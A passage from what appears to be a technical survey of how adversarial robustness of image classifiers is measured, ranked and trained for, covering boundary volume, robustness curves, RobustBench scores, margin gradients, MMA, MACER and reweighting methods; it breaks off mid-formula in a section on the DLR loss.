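Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the volume of the decision boundary within a region. This "volume" is the length of a curve in two dimensions and the area of a surface in three. Their method uses a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 for the volume of the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of a smooth boundary. When $\varepsilon$ is small, that volume is about $2\varepsilon$ times the size of the boundary, so one can estimate the boundary's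 size by drawing random points from the region and counting how many lie within $\varepsilon$ of it.

In the shared example, about 6.25% of random points in a square with sides of 0.4 centred on the boundary point $(1/3, 0)$ lie within 0.01 of the boundary. The square has an area of 0.16, so the strip around the boundary has an area of 0.01. Dividing this by the strip's width, $2 \times 0.01$, gives the correct boundary length of 0.5. The sampling error depends on the number of points but not on the number of dimensions, so the method also works for images.

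Burfitt and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, to test whether a point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a network's boundary. They count a point only if the attack changes its class, so they can undercount but not overcount. The attack uses $\ell_\infty$ distance, while Weyl's formula uses $\ell_2$. They argue that in high dimensions the two distances to a nearly flat boundary differ by an almost constant factor, which would not affect comparisons between networks.

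The researchers sampled 100,000 points in small cubes around training images, and the same number around boundary points between images of different classes. They compared networks with different rates of dropout, a method that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. For convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the volume around training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes mostly rose with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks, which don't use the spatial layout of an image, showed no consistent pattern.

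The volume around training images is closely related to a robustness curve, because it is proportional to the share of randomly perturbed training images that a further change of at most $\varepsilon$ can move into another class. But $\varepsilon$ was at most 0.003 in these measurements, less than one colour level out of 255. Burfitt and colleagues compared the volumes only with accuracy on unaltered test images, so their experiments don't show whether networks with smaller boundary volumes are more robust to changes of 8/255.

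## Turning per-input distances into a ranking of classifiers

An attack on 10,000 test images produces 10,000 boundary distances for each classifier. Ranking two classifiers requires reducing each list to a number or a curve, and which classifier ranks first can depend on the summary chosen.

Two invented models show how. Both classify the same five inputs correctly, at these distances from the boundary:

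| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Mean distance | 0.44 | 0.60 | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.25 | 100% | 60% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 20% | 60% | B |
| Area under the robustness curve up to 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | A |
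| Area under the whole curve | 0.44 | 0.60 | B |

The two robustness curves cross at a perturbation size of 0.4. Model A does at least as well as B at every smaller size, and B does better between 0.4 and 1.5. At 0.5, B is far ahead, but the area under A's curve up to that size is still larger because A leads over most of the range.

The area under the whole curve is the mean distance, and B's mean is higher only because of input 5. If that distance were 0.6 instead of 1.5, B's mean would be 0.42 and A would rank first. An attacker limited to changes of 0.5 can't reach either distance, so it makes sense to measure the area only up to some cut-off. The ranking then depends on the cut-off, because A has the larger area for any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.7, and B has the larger area for any cut-off above 0.7.

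### Nearly zero minimums and fragile groups

The smallest distance is nearly useless for real classifiers. A single misclassified test input makes it zero, and excluding misclassified inputs hardly helps. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered images, and 73.71% when each colour value can change by up to 8/255. If accuracy falls steadily as the allowed change grows from zero to 8/255, each additional 1/255 causes about 250 of the 10,000 test images to be misclassified. The most fragile correctly classified image is then only about 1/250 of that step from the boundary, and a larger test set would probably contain an even more fragile one.

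The mean has the opposite problem, because large distances can offset small ones. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are cats and the others are trucks. Model B's overall mean distance is 0.60, but its mean is 0.15 for cats and 0.9 for trucks, and a perturbation of size 0.25 can change its answer on both cats but on none of the trucks.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call such a difference robustness bias. For a group $G$ and a perturbation size $\tau$, they measure it as

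$$RB(G, \tau) = \big|\Pr[d(x) > \tau \mid x \in G] - \Pr[d(x) > \tau \mid x \notin G]\big|,$$

counting only correctly classified inputs. For model B's cats, it is 1 at $\tau = 0.25$, the largest possible value. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this bias out. In one of their toy problems, two classifiers make no errors on two groups of points. With the first, an attacker with a fixed budget can change the answer for 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and with the second for 30% of both.

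Two groups with the same mean distance can still differ in how vulnerable they are. If one group has distances of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other has two distances of 0.5, both means are 0.5, but a perturbation size of 0.3 leaves half of the first group vulnerable and none of the second. Nanda and colleagues therefore plot the share of each group's inputs that lie beyond each distance. They also summarize each group by the area under that curve, which has the same weakness as the mean.

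Nanda and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs, and almost always found that some groups were less robust than others. On one face dataset, an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 altered the predicted age group of a person labelled black and female but not of one labelled white and male. They consider predicting age from faces a flawed task and use it only as an illustration. They measured distances with DeepFool and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a difference between groups could arise partly because an attack works better on one of them. They also used radii from randomized smoothing as lower bounds, but those radii apply to the smoothed classifier, and smoothing can widen the differences between classes.

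### The case for whole curves

Göpfert and colleagues proposed the robustness curve in 2019 to avoid choosing a single perturbation size. They also defined a margin curve, which counts changes in a classifier's answer whether or not the original answer was correct. This matters for ranking because a classifier that always gives the same answer has a perfect margin curve.

One of their examples comes from earlier work on the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label is 1 or $-1$. One feature equals the label with some probability, say 90%, and many others are weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are a hundred of these weak features, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.6 reduces that to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature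 is right 90% of the time under any shift below 1. The two are equally accurate at a shift of about 0.17. The averaging classifier, which is more accurate without an attack, is therefore also more robust to shifts smaller than that, but much less robust to larger ones.

A year later, Risse and colleagues found the same kind of crossing in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

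| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Some change in ranking is unsurprising because the methods were optimised against different threats, but all three perturbation sizes lie within the range that papers typically test on CIFAR-10, up to 10/255. Of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single size and only five examined many.

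Testing at a few more perturbation sizes doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of sizes, there are data and two classifiers for which the first is more robust at every size in one set and the second at every size in the other. A curve can also show signs that a network was trained to do well at the tested size. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of two networks bend at about 0.1, the size used in training, which could mean that training moved the boundary just beyond that distance from the inputs.

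Changing the norm can change the ranking of even linear classifiers. Suppose one has weights $(1, 1)$ and a score of 1.6 at some input, and another has weights $(1, 0)$ and a score of 1 there. By the distance formula, the input is further from the first classifier's boundary than from the second's in $\ell_2$ (1.13 against 1), but nearer in $\ell_\infty$ (0.8 against 1).

If a ranking needs a single number, one can ignore the part of the curve where the classifier is no longer useful. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, count the area under the curve only until accuracy drops below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, this area is 0.38 for model A and 0.42 for model B. Raising the threshold to 70% leaves A at 0.38 but lowers B to 0.18. The threshold should come from the application. For instance, a mail sorter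 with more than 5% errors may cost more than it saves. The user then chooses an acceptable accuracy instead of a perturbation size, and may find that choice easier to justify.

### Adversarial hypervolume

All these summaries depend only on where an answer changes. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, also record how confident the classifier remains before that point. Let $F(s)$ be the smallest true-class probability gap that a perturbation of size $s$ can produce, with negative gaps set to zero. The adversarial hypervolume, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

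$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} F(s)\, ds,$$

averaged over test inputs. In practice, they attack each image at ten evenly spaced sizes and add up the remaining gaps.

In the shared example, with $g = 3a + 4b - 1$, the gap at $(1, 0)$ shrinks from 0.76 to zero over a distance of 0.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the hypervolume is 0.35. Multiplying the logits by ten keeps the gap close to 1 until just before the boundary and raises the hypervolume to 0.74 without changing any prediction. The limit for an infinitely confident classifier is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, which is the area under the ordinary robustness curve divided by $\varepsilon$. The hypervolume is therefore this limit minus a deduction for low confidence.

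The deduction can be large enough to reverse a ranking. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had a robust accuracy of 72.4% and a hypervolume of 0.43, and another had 61.8% and 0.50. The first was also more accurate on unaltered images (92.4% against 86.7%), so it led at both ends of the range, and the second network's higher hypervolume probably came from confidence. The 20-step attack was rather weak, since AutoAttack lowers the two robust accuracies to 67.3% and 60.3% on RobustBench.

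Guo and colleagues had this problem with their own training method. When they removed synthetic images from it, robust accuracy fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, but the hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They suspect that overconfidence is the cause, and conclude that one needs both measures. As with boundary thickness, comparing networks rescaled to similar confidence would be a better test.

### Attack frontiers on a query budget

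A curve measured by attacks is only as accurate as the attacks themselves. Scionis and colleagues build theirs from a pool of seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and their own version of APGD, each of which supports some or all of the four norms. In addition to the basic run, they target the nine most likely wrong classes and, where a method allows it, restart from five random points. The attack frontier consists of the smallest distance that any method in the pool finds for each image.

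Running everything is too expensive for routine use, so they choose a subset with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to a higher multiple of 100 queries, up to 1,000. Compute how much closer the combined results would come to the frontier, using AttackBench's optimality score averaged over models.
3. Make the change with the largest gain per added query.
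4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no change helps.

A change that gains 0.3 points for 100 queries is therefore made before one that gains 0.5 points for 300. The procedure can miss a pair of attacks that help only in combination. But it produces nested ensembles, so a user can start with 4,000 queries per image and later extend the same run to 8,000 or 12,000.

The best single attack is not always in the best ensemble. DDN had the highest $\ell_2$ score in AttackBench, yet none of the three $\ell_2$ ensembles includes it. The 4,000-query ensemble divides its queries among APGD and two methods based on Lagrange multipliers, which presumably found most of the same perturbations as DDN.

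Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table shows how many of the held-out models an ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | AutoAttack's usual size, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 8 | 13 | 10 |
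| $\ell_2$ | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest in $\ell_2$. On one ImageNet model, at a perturbation size of 3, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3% and the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In $\ell_\infty$, at the sizes most leaderboards use, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points on average. The whole-curve comparison also somewhat disadvantages AutoAttack, because its curve is drawn with straight lines between ten tested sizes and the frontier contains only the pool's own results.

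Scionis and colleagues then ranked the models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at each of those ten sizes. Under $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. Under $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some of this movement may be noise, because 1,000 images give a standard error of about 1.5 points at a robust accuracy of 60%, and models with similar scores swap places easily. But noise would not easily explain why nearly every CIFAR-10 model moved five places or more.

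### The Defense Optimality Index

To get a ranking without a chosen size, Scionis and colleagues imagine an ideal defence that matches the most robust model in the pool on every image. Its robustness curve is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier:

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{A(f)}{A_{\text{frontier}}}.$$

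The larger of model A's and model B's distances on each of the five inputs are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.5, with a mean of 0.68. The index is $0.44/0.68 = 0.65$ for A and $0.60/0.68 = 0.88$ for B. Every model has the same denominator, and the area runs to the end of the frontier, so the index always ranks models by mean distance. The index removes the need to choose a perturbation size, but a model can still rank first because of a few very large distances. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is robust to small or large perturbations, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them.

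The table gives the index, in per cent, and the rank among the 20 CIFAR-10 models for four training methods.

| Trained against | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 36.0 (13th) | 25.5 (14th) | 54.2 (16th) | 87.7 (1st) |
| $\ell_2$ | 50.1 (5th) | 64.1 (2nd) | 82.0 (1st) | 54.5 (12th) |
| $\ell_1$ | 63.4 (3rd) | 81.9 (1st) | 73.9 (3rd) | 43.3 (16th) |
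| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 64.6 (2nd) | 60.0 (3rd) | 60.4 (7th) | 45.6 (15th) |

The best model under $\ell_\infty$ is in the bottom half under every other norm. At the usual perturbation size of 8/255 it ranks third, with a robust accuracy of 66.5% against 67.8% for the two leaders, so its overall lead under $\ell_\infty$ must come from other sizes.

A value of 87.7% is a fraction of what the other models in the pool achieve. It doesn't mean that the model resists 87.7% of attacks, or that it is safe against a perturbation of any particular size. If all the models in the pool are fragile, a fragile model can score close to 100%. One also can't compare values across norms or datasets, because each has its own frontier.

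The values also change when the pool changes. If we add a model C that misclassifies inputs 1 to 4 and has a distance of 3.5 on input 5, the frontier's mean rises to 1.08. The index then falls to 0.41 for A and 0.56 for B, although neither model has changed. Model C gets 0.65 and ranks first despite its four errors. A useless classifier can similarly have a high average certified radius. Scionis and colleagues have fixed and released their pool so that new models are compared with the same frontier. This keeps the values comparable, but they still depend on the choice of pool.

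A model that merely obstructs gradients would distort the ranking in a similar way. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the distances measured for such a model could be far too large, which would raise its index and lower those of the other models.

The same uncertainty affects a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues suggest, which is to reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. Further queries can only lower the new model's curve, so stopping early saves two thirds of the queries. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it, so the decision depends on the attacks being about equally effective on both models.

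### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench remains the standard public ranking. It runs AutoAttack at one perturbation size per leaderboard and also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence. It ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each. As of April 2026, the newest entries on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 dated from 2024. The leader, a large convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

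The second-place entry shows why the adapted attacks matter. It is the same network with an added operator, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would put it first, but 73.10% under a version of APGD that approximates the operator's gradient. Further down the ranking, a network built on differential equations drops from 71.28% to 64.20% under perturbations transferred from a related model. On ImageNet, Bunzel lists a MeanSparse transformer with a robust accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack, a figure that deserves the same caution.

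These scores leave out accuracy at other perturbation sizes, how errors are distributed among classes, and how the models perform under sparse changes, for which RobustBench has no leaderboard. They do include accuracy on unaltered images, which is the robustness curve's value at zero. This is enough to show that some of the curves cross. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the top entry classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.66% at 8/255. The third-placed entry, an ensemble called MixedNUTS, scores 83.08% and 41.80%.

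MixedNUTS is almost eight points more accurate with no perturbation and less than one point less accurate at 8/255. If both accuracy curves were straight lines, they would cross at about 7.2/255, and MixedNUTS would have the higher average accuracy, 62.4% against 58.9%. But the real curves may bend, and an ensemble could lose most of its lead at very small perturbation sizes, so choosing between the two would require testing attacks at several sizes below 8/255.

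## Which measures have usable gradients, and what they cost

To rank trained classifiers by robustness, we need only one number for each. To train a more robust classifier, or to attack one, we also need a gradient, which describes how that number changes under small changes to the input or the weights. Evasion attacks, which alter images at test time, use the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which has one entry per trainable parameter. An attacker who poisons the training data also needs the weight gradient, because poisoned data affects robustness only by changing the weights.

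In the shared example, the score is $g = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, with $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 4$ and $c = -1$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the logit gap is 2. Its gradient with respect to the input is $(w_1, w_2) = (3, 4)$, and its gradient with respect to the parameters $(w_1, w_2, c)$ is $(a, b, 1) = (1, 0, 1)$.

### The output gap

The logit gap has both gradients almost everywhere, and one backward pass can compute them together. The exceptions occur when class scores tie. If two rival classes tie for second place, the gradient jumps as the runner-up changes. At a tie for first place, the gap between the top two scores has a kink because it can't fall below zero, but the true-class gap passes smoothly from positive to negative.

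Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, found these jumps troublesome enough in training to replace the largest rival logit with a smooth maximum:

$$\tilde{M}(x) = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}.$$

With logits of 5 for the true class and 3 for each of two rivals, the exact gap is 2 and the soft gap is 1.31. The soft gap is never larger than the exact gap, and with $K$ classes it is smaller by at most $\log(K-1)$. All the rivals contribute to the soft gap's gradient, so the gradient no longer jumps when a different rival becomes the largest.

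The probability gap is also differentiable, but its gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. In the example, its input gradient has length 1.05, and multiplying the logits by ten reduces that to about 0.0000002.

Training a classifier for a large logit gap may not make it more robust, because gradient ascent can widen the gap by scaling up the weights, which doesn't move the decision boundary.

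### Robust accuracy and vote counts

Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ changes only when an image's boundary distance crosses $\varepsilon$. A tiny change to the weights usually moves no image across, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adversarial training instead minimises a surrogate, the cross-entropy loss on attacked images. The area under the whole robustness curve has a usable gradient because it is an average of boundary distances, each of which changes smoothly with the weights.

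Randomized smoothing has a similar problem, but only because of sampling. In the example, the exact probability that a noisy copy of the input gets class 1 is $\Phi(g / (\sigma\|w\|_2))$, a smooth function of the weights. But nobody can compute this probability for a deep network, and an estimate from 16 noisy copies is the number of votes for class 1 divided by 16. Changing $w_1$ from 3 to 3.001 will almost certainly change none of the votes, so the estimate gives no useful gradient. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the differentiable expectation from its sampled estimate in this way.

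### A smooth replacement for boundary thickness

Boundary thickness, as Yang and colleagues measure it, also depends on a count, which is how many of 128 points on a segment have a probability difference $u$ that lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small change in the weights usually leaves this count unchanged.

A product of two sigmoids can stand in for the indicator. With $S(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$, let

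$$s_\tau(u) = S\!\left(\frac{u - \alpha}{\tau}\right) S\!\left(\frac{\beta - u}{\tau}\right).$$

This is close to 1 between the levels and close to 0 outside them, and it approaches the indicator as $\tau$ shrinks. It only illustrates how one could make thickness trainable, and Yang and colleagues did not test it. On the segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.4, -0.8)$, with levels 0 and 0.75 and $\tau = 0.05$, it gives a thickness of 0.37, compared with the exact 0.39. A smaller $\tau$ would be more accurate, but only the few points very close to a level would contribute to the gradient.

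Thickness isn't necessarily a good objective just because it has a gradient. The exact thickness in the example is $\ln 7 / \|w\|_2$, so gradient ascent on it shrinks both weights and leaves $c$ unchanged. Lowering the weights by 1% thickens the boundary from 0.389 to 0.393 but moves it closer to the input, from a distance of 0.400 to 0.398.

This would also take a lot of computation. Each training image would need an attack of about 40 passes to find the far end of the segment, then 128 forward and 128 backward passes. Ordinary adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs about 20 passes per image.

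### The weight gradient of boundary distance

Boundary distance is the result of a search, so it isn't obvious that it has a gradient at all. It does, and the formula is simple. Let $\hat{x}$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$, where the true-class gap $M$ is zero. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights changes the gap at $\hat{x}$ by

$$\eta = \nabla_\theta M(\hat{x}) \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

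If $\eta$ is positive, $\hat{x}$ is now on the correct side, and a perturbation has to go further to close the remaining gap. By Hölder's inequality, the gap near $\hat{x}$ can fall by at most $\|\nabla_x M(\hat{x})\|_q$ per unit of distance, so the boundary is now $\eta / \|\nabla_x M(\hat{x})\|_q$ further away. The nearest point may also slide sideways along the boundary, but to first order this doesn't affect the distance. Therefore

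$$\nabla_\theta\, d_p(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta M(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x M(\hat{x})\|_q}.$$

In the shared example, the nearest boundary point in the $\ell_2$ norm is $(0.76, -0.32)$. The gradient of the score there with respect to $(w_1, w_2, c)$ is $(0.76, -0.32, 1)$, and dividing it by 5 gives $(0.152, -0.064, 0.2)$. Differentiating the distance formula $(w_1 + c)/\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$ directly gives the same result.

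The second entry measures an effect of $w_2$ that the gap does not capture. Raising $w_2$ does not change the gap at $(1, 0)$, because $b$ is zero there, but it tilts the boundary towards the input. At $w_2 = 4.5$ the gap is still 2, but the distance has fallen to 0.37. Scaling up the weights does not change the distance, so the dot product of the distance gradient with $(3, 4, -1)$ is exactly zero.

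Boundary distance also has an input gradient, here $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points straight away from the boundary. This gradient is no use in an evasion attack, because computing it requires $\hat{x}$, the point the attack is meant to find. Attacks use the gradient of the gap or of a loss instead.

Ding and colleagues derived the weight gradient for smooth norms. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* gives the form above, which also covers the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and shows that the formula still describes how the boundary moves even if the search finds only a locally nearest point. An older method differentiates the first-order estimate of the distance at the original input. This requires second derivatives of the network, which take a lot of computation, and the estimate can be far off.

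### Training on the boundary

MMA (Max-Margin Adversarial) training uses this gradient to push the boundary away from each image until it reaches a chosen distance $d_{\max}$. For each batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. Attack each correctly classified image with PGD, using the distance found for it last time as the limit. Then search along the line from the image through the result for the point where the soft gap is zero.
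3. If this point is closer than $d_{\max}$, compute the cross-entropy loss there.
4. Update the weights to lower these losses together with the loss on unaltered images.

Cross-entropy works here because the soft gap is zero exactly where the true class has a probability of one half. There, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −1/2 times the gradient of the soft gap, so lowering the loss raises the gap. MMA leaves out the denominator of the distance gradient, so it moves the boundary in the right direction for each image but doesn't weight the images correctly relative to each other.

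Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation size for every image. Ding and colleagues prove that, with the logit gap as the loss, this maximises a lower bound on an image's distance to the boundary if the perturbation size is smaller than that distance, and an upper bound if it is larger. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the distance increases, so an image that starts close to the boundary may stay there. In their $\ell_2$ experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of a sample of training images were within 0.05 of the boundary after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after MMA.

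Their $\ell_\infty$ results on CIFAR-10 show the practical advantage, which is that MMA tolerates an over-ambitious target:

| Training | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Fixed size 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Fixed size 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |

These figures come from repeated PGD attacks and perturbations transferred between models. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* later compared MMA with ordinary adversarial training, using AutoAttack and a different training set-up. MMA did worse at both 8/255 (44.0% against 53.2%) and 16/255 (13.8% against 16.1%). The evidence for MMA's robustness is therefore weak, even though its gradient is correct.

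The same paper introduces a rival method, DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), and uses the distance gradient to examine ordinary adversarial training. Multiplying the gradient by the weight change in a training step gives the speed at which the boundary moves away from an image. In one step of adversarial training, the boundary moved towards about 29% of the correctly classified images that were already within 8/255 of it. Some of this may be unavoidable, since changing the weights to move the boundary away from one image also changes its distance from others.

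DyART keeps the denominator and gives closer images more weight, although with the published settings an image on the boundary counts only 1.2 times as much as one at the cut-off of 16/255. It searches for the nearest point on the soft boundary, which saves computation because FAB would otherwise need a gradient for every class. It also sharpens the smooth maximum so that, with ten classes, the soft gap is at most 0.44 below the true gap. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.7% at 8/255, 1.5 points above adversarial training and only 0.4 points above TRADES.

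### A soft certified radius

Deterministic certificates are fairly easy to differentiate. A Lipschitz radius is an output gap divided by a constant, and interval bounds consist of sums, products and maxima, so both have gradients except at kinks. Randomized smoothing is harder to differentiate because it relies on vote counts.

MACER (MAximizing the CErtified Radius) solves this by averaging the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies instead of counting their votes. If $\bar{p}_y$ is the average probability of the true class and $\bar{p}_j$ the highest average among its rivals, the soft radius is

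$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}_y) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}_j)\right).$$

Zhai and colleagues prove that this is a valid certificate for the classifier that predicts the class with the highest average probability. A certificate used in practice has to account for sampling error, but an estimate is enough for training.

In the shared example with $\sigma = 0.5$, numerically integrating the sigmoid over the noise gives an average probability of 0.744 for class 1, compared with a vote share of 0.788. The soft radius is therefore $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.744) \approx 0.33$, while the hard radius and the true distance are both 0.4. The soft radius is smaller because copies near the boundary contribute less than a full vote.

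Multiplying the logits by ten pushes nearly every copy's probability close to 0 or 1 and raises the soft radius to 0.399. Dividing them by ten lowers it to 0.06. MACER multiplies the logits by 16 before the softmax to keep the soft radius close to the hard one, but only in the radius term of the loss. Zhai and colleagues found that this kept training stable.

A few very safe images could still dominate an update, because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ rises from 2.5 at a probability of 0.5 to about 2,500 at 0.9999. MACER therefore drops an image from the radius term once its radius reaches $4\sigma$, which bounds the slope. It trains on misclassified images with cross-entropy alone.

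The table compares three methods on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$. SmoothAdv is adversarial training against the smoothed classifier.

| Training | Hours | Average radius | Certified at 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 1.3 | 0.416 | 75% | 60% | 26% |
| SmoothAdv | 82.9 | 0.538 | 74% | 67% | 47% |
| MACER | 61.6 | 0.556 | 81% | 71% | 43% |

The average radius can be misleading, but here MACER also does better than plain noisy training at every radius. It does better than SmoothAdv at small radii but worse at 0.75. MACER takes 47 times as long as plain noisy training, partly because it uses 16 noisy copies per image and nearly three times as many passes through the training set.

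*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER increases the average radius by 10% to 20% but takes more than ten times as much computation to train. The CIFAR-10 gain in the table is larger, at 34%. On ImageNet, with only two noisy copies per image, the gain was 16% for about twice the computation. An attacker can also use the soft radius. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) uses it as the objective for creating poisoned training data.

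### Measures as weights

A measure without a gradient can still influence training by determining how much each image's loss counts. This weight is fixed during each update, so the measure doesn't need to be differentiated.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a method, GAIRAT, that counts the PGD steps an image survives before the network misclassifies it. Few steps suggest that the boundary is near. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives the weight for an image that survives $\kappa$ of at most $K$ steps as

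$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big).$$

With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, an image that survives three steps gets a weight of 0.98, and one that survives seven gets 0.02. An image that survives all ten gets 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on training.

Step counts measure distance only crudely. If each step has length 0.1, two inputs at distances of 0.31 and 0.39 both take four steps in the linear example. The count also depends on the path the attack takes. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an image whose prediction ordinary PGD failed to change in 50 steps, with the loss no longer rising after about the 14th. A version with momentum and better-chosen step lengths changed the prediction at the 15th step. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable image as one of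 the safest.

Wang and colleagues propose to use the true-class probability gap instead, which they call the probabilistic margin. They compute it on either the original or the attacked image, and the weight falls smoothly as the gap grows:

$$\omega \propto S\big(-\gamma(\text{gap} - \beta)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight falls and $\beta$ sets where it falls. The gap is continuous, and for a given image it doesn't depend on how the attack reached that image. But the attack determines which image is reached, so a weak attack can still produce a poor weight.

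The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first under PGD and then under AutoAttack. The last column uses the gap on attacked images.

| Training loss | No weights | Attack steps | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.9% / 44.9% | 54.1% / 36.3% | 55.3% / 44.1% |
| MART | 53.5% / 48.4% | 53.2% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 47.2% |
| TRADES | 52.7% / 48.1% | 51.7% / 44.4% | 53.7% / 50.6% |

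Weighting by the probability gap beats weighting by step counts every time, but under AutoAttack it beats using no weights only with TRADES. Even that gain is doubtful, since in the comparison that included DyART, TRADES scored 50.1% with probability-gap weights and 54.3% without them. The table shows most clearly that PGD can be misleading. Step counting seems to improve adversarial training by five points under PGD but makes it almost nine points worse under AutoAttack.

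### Saturated scores and the DLR loss

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

When the network is nearly certain of the true class, every $p_i$ in this sum is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can still use a tiny gradient because it needs only the signs. But if the values are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, the attack has no direction to move in.

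In the shared example, let the logits of classes 1 and 2 be $g$ and 0, and add a third class with a constant logit of $-2$, which is never the largest. At $(1, 0)$ the logits are 2, 0 and $-2$, and the cross-entropy gradient has length 0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 puts class 1's logit 200 above the next largest, so the other probabilities are at most $e^{-200}$. This is below the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and the attack never leaves its starting point, although the boundary is still only 0.4 away.

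Croce and Hein designed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{M(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

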